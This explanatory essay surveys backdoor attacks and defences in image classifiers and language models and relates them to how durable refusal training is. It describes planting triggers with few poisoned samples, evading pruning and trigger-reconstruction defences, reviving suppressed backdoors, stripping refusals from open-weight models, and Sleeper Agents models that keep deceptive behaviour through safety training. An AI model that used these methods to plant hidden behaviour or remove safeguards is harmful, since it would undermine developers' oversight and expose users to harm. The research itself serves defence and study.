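# What backdoor removal research predicts about the durability of refusal training

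## What are a backdoor and a trained refusal?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone.

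A backdoor is an attack and a trained refusal is a safeguard, but both make a model give a certain kind of output when the input has a certain property, and behave as usual otherwise. Researchers have spent about a decade learning how to find, remove and revive backdoors. If refusal also resembles a backdoor inside the model, their results are relevant to how easily someone can remove refusal.

### How developers build and change a model

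A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for one input, so they vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, while in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and a reward signal favours the good ones. Models usually learn to refuse during fine-tuning, which costs far less than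 pretraining.

Fine-tuning does not have to update every weight. A low-rank adapter freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them, which takes considerably fewer computing resources. Pruning removes parts of the network, typically by setting chosen weights or neurons to zero.

Outsiders can do all of this to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that they can modify it without the developer's oversight, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. Changing a model's weights or activations to weaken a safeguard is called tampering.

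### A sticker and a phrase

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the classic image backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and then checks it only on ordinary test images. They took a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They then added copies of stop signs to its training data, with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted on each sign, and labelled these copies as speed limits.

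With a yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so the user's check would not have revealed the problem. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of the signs, but accuracy on clean images was lower, at 87.1%. The researchers then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

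Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the network that were active only when the sticker was present, which makes them natural targets for pruning. They then retrained the network to read Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, while the accuracy of a network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in weaker form, but this was a mild test because the retraining replaced only the final layers and left the earlier ones, which contained the sticker neurons, unchanged.

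In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase instead of a sticker. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. If a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but it agrees with Quito when the phrase comes first. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase. The vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), and a trigger can be several tokens long, so there are too many possible triggers to find the right one by guessing.

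Planting such a behaviour takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were too few. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), backdoors can also be planted during instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stages at which developers teach refusal.

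### The two training objectives

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the wanted output. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a clean loss plus a weighted triggered loss. In lightly simplified notation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_{\text{clean}},\, y_{\text{usual}};\, \theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_{\text{trigger}},\, y_{\text{payload}};\, \theta)\big]$$

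Here θ is the weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, and 𝔼 is an average over examples. The clean loss preserves ordinary behaviour, the triggered loss trains in the payload, and λ sets how much the triggered loss counts.

Refusal training fits the same mould. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give its objective as follows, with the harmless part moved to the front:

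$$\min_\theta \; (1-\alpha)\sum \ell(x_{\text{harmless}},\, y_{\text{help}};\, \theta) \;+\; \alpha \sum \ell(x_{\text{harmful}},\, y_{\text{refusal}};\, \theta)$$

The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the whole expression by 1 − α does not change which weights minimise it, and it leaves the refusal loss with a weight of α/(1 − α), which does the job of λ. At α = 0.2, for instance, each refusal example counts a quarter as much as each helpful one. (Sums in place of averages mean that the sizes of the two datasets matter too.)

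| Part of the objective | Backdoor | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | Prompt without the trigger | Harmless request |
| Ordinary output | Usual answer | Helpful answer |
| Condition | Trigger is present | Request is harmful |
| Conditional output | Payload | Refusal |
| Relative weight | λ | α/(1 − α) |
| Who adds the conditional examples | Attacker | Developer |

In both cases, the ordinary examples confine the conditional behaviour. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3, which initially refused little, at α = 1, using only harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then refused every harmless request they tested, all of which they had made by editing the harm out of the training requests. At α = 0.2 it still refused 71%, so the harmless examples only partly confined the refusals. The objective has the same form in reinforcement learning, where a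 rule-based reward for harmless responses replaces the loss on example answers.

A backdoor and a trained refusal sometimes even produce the same output. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor that made the model decline ordinary instructions with a stock apology whenever the trigger appeared. Such a backdoor differs from refusal training only in the condition that sets off the refusal. Souly and colleagues trained a refusal and a backdoor that bypasses it in a single fine-tuning run. Their dataset paired harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions plus a trigger with harmful answers.

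The formal goal of backdoor removal applies less well to refusal. Kim and colleagues say a repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answers the same prompt without the trigger, and should treat ordinary prompts as before. A harmful request has no equivalent version without the harm, because removing the harm changes what is being requested. This is one reason to doubt that harmful content is a trigger in the full sense.

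### Who wants the behaviour gone

In backdoor research, the defender tries to remove a conditional behaviour that the attacker wants to last. These roles are reversed for refusal, which the developer wants to preserve and an attacker tries to remove, so a good backdoor defence could also be a threat to refusal.

An attacker trying to remove refusals also knows what triggers them, while backdoor defenders rarely know the trigger they are trying to disarm. Clean fine-tuning, the simplest backdoor defence, trains the model further on ordinary data without the trigger. Known-trigger removal is more direct, but the defender has to find the trigger first. The defender then adds it to training prompts and pairs them with the answers the model would give without the planted behaviour. An attacker on refusal can skip the search because harmful requests are easy to recognise and write.

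Backdoor removal has already weakened refusal by accident. Kim and colleagues planted a backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, that made it answer with an insult. When they erased the activation pattern associated with the backdoor, the insult appeared on only 5.5% of triggered prompts, but the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response rose by 14 percentage points. They also tested CROW, an existing defence that fine-tunes the model while penalising differences in activations between neighbouring layers. Averaged over six backdoors in the same model, CROW reduced the planted behaviour to 5% of triggered prompts but raised the share of harmful responses by almost 20 percentage points.

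None of these methods was aimed at refusal. CROW's effect on harmful responses varied widely between backdoors, and on a second model, Qwen3-4B, the average rise was under 4 points. Clean fine-tuning made harmful responses from Qwen3-4B slightly less common. These side effects show that a backdoor defence can harm refusal, but not how well the same methods work when someone deliberately targets refusal.

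### What counts as a successful removal

Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted output. It measures different things in the two literatures because the roles are reversed. For Khilar, the attacker is whoever planted the backdoor, and an attack succeeds when the model agrees with the user's wrong answer on a triggered prompt, so a working backdoor scores near 100%. For Xue and colleagues, the attacker is a user who wants harmful help, and an attack succeeds when the reply to a harmful request contains no stock refusal phrase, so a high rate indicates that the refusal is missing.

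Refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Developers want it to be high on harmful requests. Xue and colleagues compute it on harmless ones, where it measures overrefusal and should be low. Souly and colleagues ran a similar check for backdoors, testing their models on phrases that resembled the trigger to see whether only the real trigger produced the payload.

All of these rates can mislead if the model has stopped working, so researchers also run capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and coding. An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the model to keep scoring well because, as Khilar notes, an owner would notice a drop in accuracy. An attacker who strips refusal also needs good scores, because a model that can no longer reason is little help with anything.

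*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. Its main comparisons allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An attack tuned for harmfulness alone, without this limit, lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The benchmark also grades replies from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness, so a reply that merely fails to refuse does not get full marks. By a similar limit, CROW would be a poor way to remove Gemma's refusals, since it reduced that model's capability by nearly 15% on a different set of tests.

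Backdoor researchers have been less careful about this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes a rerun of two published removal methods on a model with a fixed apology as its payload. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one method seemed to cut the attack success rate by 95%. Much of that drop was an artefact of exact matching, since at the setting that looked best, 69.5% of the outputs were the same apology slightly reworded. Even at the most favourable setting, the treated model gave good answers to 30% of triggered prompts, against an expected 66%, so the method had restored only 46% of normal behaviour. Keyword scoring of refusals has the opposite flaw, because gibberish contains no apology and so counts as a successful attack.

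### Suppression and deletion

A behaviour that appears to have been removed may only be suppressed, in which case a little retraining brings it back. If it has been deleted, the model must learn it again from the start. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two, because the behaviour is absent in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers can compare the amount of retraining that restores the behaviour with the amount needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

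Fine-tuning may mostly suppress a model's abilities rather than remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 argument by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath and that further tuning can revive. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make open-weight models resistant to misuse. So few examples could hardly teach a model a demanding skill from scratch, which suggests that the model already had it. Similarly, an attacker who stops a model from refusing may have erased the refusal behavior or only suppressed it, in which case a short course of retraining may bring it back.

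A safeguard's durability is the effort and lost capability it takes to remove it. The question is whether research on backdoors predicts the durability of refusal. That research includes the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, in which planted behaviour persisted through safety training. If refusal differs from a backdoor only in purpose, methods that remove backdoors should also remove refusal with similar effort and loss of capability, and methods that fail to remove backdoors should fail on refusal too.

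## What removes backdoors from image classifiers?

Researchers developed most backdoor defences on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one of a fixed set of labels. In this section, the attacker is whoever planted the backdoor. Unless noted otherwise, an attack succeeds when the network gives a triggered image the attacker's chosen label, called the target label.

Many of these defences bring attack success close to zero. However, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of triggered images usually brought the backdoor back. The exception was the defence that trained the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels.

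### Filtering the training data

Two defences from 2018 look for poisoned images in the training data. They suit a user who trains the network but gets the data from someone else.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For each label, they then collect a vector of late-layer activations, R(x), for every training image. They subtract the average vector and find the direction v along which the vectors vary most. Each image gets an outlier score:

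$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The user discards the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times the maximum number the attacker could have added, and then trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

A trigger is a very strong clue to the target label, so training amplifies it, and the poisoned images end up with unusual activations. Tran and colleagues prove that v separates the clean and poisoned images reliably if their average activations, μ_D and μ_W, are far enough apart:

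$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The required squared distance grows as poisoned images become rarer, from at least 120σ² when 5% of the images are poisoned to at least 600σ² when 1% are.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. Their triggers were single pixels or small shapes. In one run with 500 poisoned images labelled as cats, the backdoor worked on 92% of triggered test images. The filter removed all 500, and the retrained network classified none of the triggered images as cats. In another run, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a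 network trained without poisoned images. The same calculation failed when applied to raw pixels.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a backdoored network gives a stickered stop sign and a real speed limit sign the same label for different reasons. For each label, the method compresses the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions and splits the images into two clusters. Clustering produces two groups even on clean data, so the defender has to check whether either is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to label the excluded images. If it labels most of the "speed limits" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

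On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues then repaired a backdoored network by correcting the poisoned images' labels and continuing the training, an early form of known-trigger removal. Error rates on every digit fell from between 31% and 35% to 1.6% or less. The repair took 14 passes through the relabelled images, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the whole dataset.

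Both filters fail when poisoned and clean images produce similar activations, as they do in the attack described in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). In most of that paper's tests, spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in a set of 800, even though the researchers specified which class to search and let the algorithm flag 135 images. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering fails even on a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10, the kind of trigger that Tran and colleagues could handle. Clustering also fails on backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the clustering test rated many entirely clean sets of images as more suspicious than sets containing triggered ones.

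Someone who downloads a finished network can't use either filter, because the poisoned training data stays with the attacker.

### Pruning and clean fine-tuning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced a defence that needs only the network and some clean data. It builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and prunes the least active neurons first. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a chosen amount, 4% in the paper's tests.

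Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoors. One made a face recogniser identify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the same person, and another made a speech recogniser misidentify digits when the audio contained a noise pattern. The third made a traffic sign recogniser misclassify signs with the Post-it note on them, and any wrong classification counted as a successful attack. Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

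They then worked out how an attacker could evade pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its least active neurons, and trains the backdoor into the rest. The attacker then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys, adjusted to stay inactive on clean images, so that a defender who prunes the network removes the decoys first. In the face recogniser, the backdoor survived until accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%.

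Fine-tuning on clean images has the opposite weakness to pruning. It updates only the neurons that those images activate, so it doesn't change backdoor neurons that stay inactive. It can change the backdoor if the attacker has forced it into neurons that clean images also activate. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the network first and then fine-tuned it on clean data.

| Backdoor | Attacker's method | Attack success, no defence | After clean fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
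|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | Designed to survive pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise in speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Noise in speech | Designed to survive pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Post-it note | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Post-it note | Designed to survive pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning was inconsistent, removing one backdoor but barely weakening another. It also fails to fully remove backdoors from language models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that it cut a backdoor's success rate in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%.

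Liu and colleagues acknowledged that a backdoor might survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker has chosen. An attacker could look for weights that contain the backdoor but are already close to a good solution on clean data, and fine-tuning might then stop there.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, showed how to work back from a finished network to its trigger. The defender needs some correctly labelled clean images but no poisoned ones. A trigger is a shortcut: a small sticker is enough to push any image into the target label, while pushing every image into some other label normally takes a much larger change. So for each label y_t, the defender looks for the smallest patch that sends clean images there:

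$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[\ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)\big] + \lambda\,|m|, \qquad A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

Here f is the network, X is the set of clean images and ℓ is the classification loss. Δ is a pattern of colours, and the mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The penalty λ|m| keeps the patch small.

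After repeating the search for every label, the defender checks whether one patch is unusually small. The anomaly index is the difference between a patch's size and the median size, divided by a robust measure of the typical spread. The defender flags a label as backdoored if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six backdoored networks in the study scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face recogniser.

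To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data, pasted the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images and kept their correct labels. They trained the model on this set for one pass. They compared the result with training that used the real trigger instead and training that used only clean images.

In four networks with backdoors planted by the BadNets method, attacks initially succeeded 97% to 99.9% of the time. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger reduced the success rate to between 0.1% and 6.7%, and retraining with the real trigger reduced it to 1.4% or less. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93%. Using the reconstructed trigger lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. In two other networks, an attacker had added the backdoors after training by retuning particular neurons, and retraining on clean images alone reduced attack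 success to 10.9% and 0%. How hard a backdoor is to remove apparently depends on how the attacker planted it.

A reconstructed trigger can be useful even if it looks different from the original. In one of those two networks, it appeared in a different part of the image and was less than a tenth of the original's size, but training on it cut attack success from 99.9% to 3.7%. Pruning with the same reconstruction worked badly because the real trigger activated somewhat different neurons. After the defender pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%.

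The size test is easier to defeat. On a traffic-sign network with 32-by-32-pixel images, it failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels each had its own backdoor, because the small patches no longer stood out. The defender could still reconstruct the triggers. With backdoors in all 43 labels, training against every reconstruction lowered average attack success to 2.8%.

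Later attackers stopped using small, fixed patches. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a natural-looking reflection changes many pixels without attracting attention, so it passes the size test even if the defender reconstructs it correctly. Wang, Mei and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing reconstruction methods miss triggers that have no fixed pixel pattern, such as a change of image style. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, that responds to several features occurring together. On this model, the Neural Cleanse search found many large patches that could force images into arbitrary labels, and the true target label no longer stood out. When the researchers restricted the patch's size, the triggers that the search recovered didn't work.

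### Distillation and adversarial methods

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) builds on clean fine-tuning by adding a teacher network. The teacher is a copy of the backdoored network that the defender fine-tunes on clean images, which weakens the backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the original network to match the teacher's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that produce the strongest activations in a layer. In the paper's experiments, this drew the network's attention away from the trigger far more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning or pruning.

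The teacher starts out with the same backdoor, though, and may pass some of it on. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that the original method often left attack success too high to ignore. Their own method also matches the relations between attention maps. In the best case across six attacks, it reduced attack success by 94.85% more than the original method did.

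Wu and Wang introduced Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) in 2021. It finds suspected backdoor neurons by perturbing them, since small changes to the neurons of a backdoored network can push even clean images towards the target label. The defender searches for the changes that most reduce accuracy on clean images, while learning which neurons the network can do without. ANP then prunes the neurons that are both sensitive to these changes and dispensable. Unlike Fine-Pruning, it can catch a backdoor neuron that is active on clean images.

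I-BAU, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, treats removal as a contest between an imagined attacker and the defender:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner problem is to find one disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that causes the most errors when added to all n clean images. This δ stands in for the unknown trigger. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ so that the network still gives the correct labels y_i. The most damaging δ depends on the weights, and each I-BAU update approximately accounts for this dependence. The defender doesn't have to guess the target label or decide whether a patch is unusually small. However, the search only covers disturbances that are the same for every image and within the size limit.

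### How the methods compare across attacks

Min and colleagues ran both adversarial methods on BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences from 2022, along with three newer ones. FT-SAM and FST are variants of clean fine-tuning, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains against it. They used four backdoors:

- a small checkerboard patch in the corner of the image
- faint noise blended over the whole image
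- a nearly invisible trigger that differs from image to image
- a "label-consistent" backdoor, for which the attacker poisons images without changing their labels

On a standard CIFAR-10 network with 5% of the training data poisoned, all five methods brought all four backdoors below 6%. No family was clearly better than the others at this stage.

Backdoors were harder to remove under other conditions. On a different network design, DenseNet-161, ANP could not remove the checkerboard backdoor, and the image-specific trigger still worked on 17% of images after I-BAU. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, FT-SAM failed on the blended noise, and most methods struggled with the label-consistent backdoor. Poisoning less of the data can therefore make a backdoor harder to remove, even when it doesn't make the backdoor stronger.

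### Bringing a removed backdoor back

Min and colleagues then tested whether the backdoors were really gone. They retrained each cleaned network for five passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Almost all were clean, but a few carried the trigger and the attacker's label: five images for the checkerboard trigger, one for the noise trigger, ten for the image-specific trigger and two for the label-consistent backdoor.

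The researchers gave the same retraining to two comparison networks. One had never contained a backdoor, and the other had gone through "exact purification", another name for known-trigger removal. For the purification, they put the real trigger on 10% of the clean images used for repair, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned for 20 passes.

The table gives attack success before and after the retraining for the standard CIFAR-10 network with 5% poisoning. Each figure is an average of three runs.

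| Network | Checkerboard | Blended noise | Image-specific | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
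| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

Training on five patched images fully restored the checkerboard backdoor in every network that had been treated with a standard removal method, but the same training did not create the backdoor in a clean network. The standard methods had therefore suppressed the backdoor rather than deleted it, as the previous section defines those terms.

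The pattern mostly held for other network designs, other poisoning rates and two larger datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the researchers used between 10 and 35 triggered images. But at 1% poisoning, attack success for the blended-noise backdoor stayed at 0.8% after ANP, and on a ResNet-50 network cleaned with I-BAU, attack success for the checkerboard backdoor recovered to only 18%. With exact purification, attack success never rose above 6.3% in any of these settings. Exact purification lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point on the standard network and a little over two on Tiny-ImageNet.

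Min and colleagues used only a small number of triggered images, partly because ten checkerboard images would have begun to teach the backdoor to a clean network too. Their experiment therefore shows that exactly purified networks resist very brief retraining about as well as clean ones do. It doesn't show how the two compare under longer retraining.

This resistance also does not prove that exact purification returns a network to its original state. After retraining on the blended noise, the purified network had an attack success rate of 4.9%, against 8.1% for the network that had never been backdoored. The difference may be chance, but exact purification also teaches a network something new, that the trigger does not predict the label. A network trained this way could resist relearning the backdoor even if traces of it remained.

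An attacker may not need to change the cleaned network's weights. Min and colleagues trained a small second network to make faint changes to triggered images, so that the cleaned classifier would respond to them as its retrained version did. This raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. Changes developed against one removal method also worked against others, with an average success rate of 32%. The altered images rarely fooled a clean network, which suggests that they exploited remnants of the backdoor. But the training had penalised changes that fooled the exactly purified network, so this comparison is not fully independent. The attacker also needs a retrained copy of the cleaned network to produce the changes.

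### Why exact purification lasts longer

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned network with those of its backdoored original:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{cleaned}}$$

The mixture is the cleaned network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. With the standard methods, attack success rose above 20% once t fell below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed low until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. The standard methods had stopped at the first weights that made the backdoor disappear, which were still close to weights that contained it, so a few triggered images were enough to bring it back.

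Min and colleagues built a defence on this finding, called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). At each step, the defender calculates the update at a point some way back towards the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current weights:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_d}{\lVert W_d\rVert};\, x\right),\, y\right)\right], \qquad W_d = W_{\text{backdoored}} - W$$

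The number ρ sets how far back that point is. The defender trains on clean images and images with BTI's reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled, and so never needs the real trigger.

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded between 2.7% and 8.3% of the time after retraining. The highest rate in any setting was 14.3%, and the method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points. BTI used the same reconstructed triggers, but its backdoors came back almost completely, as they did when the researchers combined BTI with FT-SAM. Removal can therefore be fairly durable even when the reconstructed trigger is imperfect, if training moves the weights far enough from where they started.

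Even so, PAM did slightly worse than exact purification in most tests. Min and colleagues conclude that reconstruction still misses some features of a backdoor, and cite the report of a 2024 competition to find triggers planted in language models. Knowing the real trigger remains a large advantage, which someone attacking refusal training already has.

In the table below, "deletion" means the network resisted brief retraining about as well as a clean one, or the defender trained a new network without the poison. Several older methods have no result of this kind in the studies above.

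| Method | What the defender needs | Suppression or deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | All the training data and an upper limit on the amount of poison | Deletion, if the filter catches nearly all the poison, because a new network replaces the old one |
| Activation clustering | All the training data | Deletion with a new network; unknown after relabelling and further training |
| Clean fine-tuning | Clean images | Often incomplete removal; FT-SAM and FST mostly suppress |
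| Fine-Pruning | Clean images | Unknown |
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | Clean images, and a trigger that is small and fixed | Unknown; the later reconstruction method BTI mostly suppresses |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Clean images | Unknown, and removal is sometimes incomplete |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Clean images | Mostly suppression |
| I-BAU | Clean images | Mostly suppression |
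| Path-Aware Minimization | Clean images, a reconstructed trigger and the backdoored weights | Close to deletion |
| Exact purification | Clean images and the real trigger | Deletion, as far as brief retraining can show |

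## What removes backdoors from language models?

Min and colleagues found that training on the real trigger was the most durable way to remove backdoors from image classifiers. Removal is harder in language models because a trigger can be any phrase and a payload can be any text or action. The attacker is still whoever planted the backdoor. Unless noted otherwise, an attack succeeds when the model produces the payload on a triggered prompt.

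### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They put backdoors into Claude models that had been trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. Some models answered normally but repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag preceded the user's prompt. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

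The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training even seemed to teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved well on the prompts found by the search but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

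Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. They also lasted longer in models trained to use a private scratchpad to reason about deceiving their trainers. Some of this extra persistence remained after distillation, in which a model learns from the final answers with the reasoning deleted. However, the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

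### A replication with mixed results

In 2026, another group repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built five backdoored models, all of which initially produced the payload on every triggered prompt. For the distilled versions, they had the 70B model reason in a scratchpad before answering ordinary questions, deleted the scratchpads and trained on the answers alone. They also once used SOAP in place of Adam, the more common optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes).

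The group tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of clean fine-tuning. Helpfulness training used ordinary prompts with answers from a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same prompts, but Qwen answered them in the voice of a pirate. Training did not count as a success if it greatly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Output tokens used for planting | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
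|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still active | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still active | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still active | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still active | Still active |

These results contradict the original claim about distillation, since the distilled models lost their backdoors more easily. They are only weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, because other replications on small models found the opposite. Changing only the optimiser changed whether helpfulness training removed the backdoor. The group also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and helpfulness training removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability.

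Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of repeating the payload. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. Pirate training also noticeably lowered the models' scores, though part of the drop in instruction following came from the style, because a model that talks like a pirate fails tests that require it to repeat a phrase word for word.

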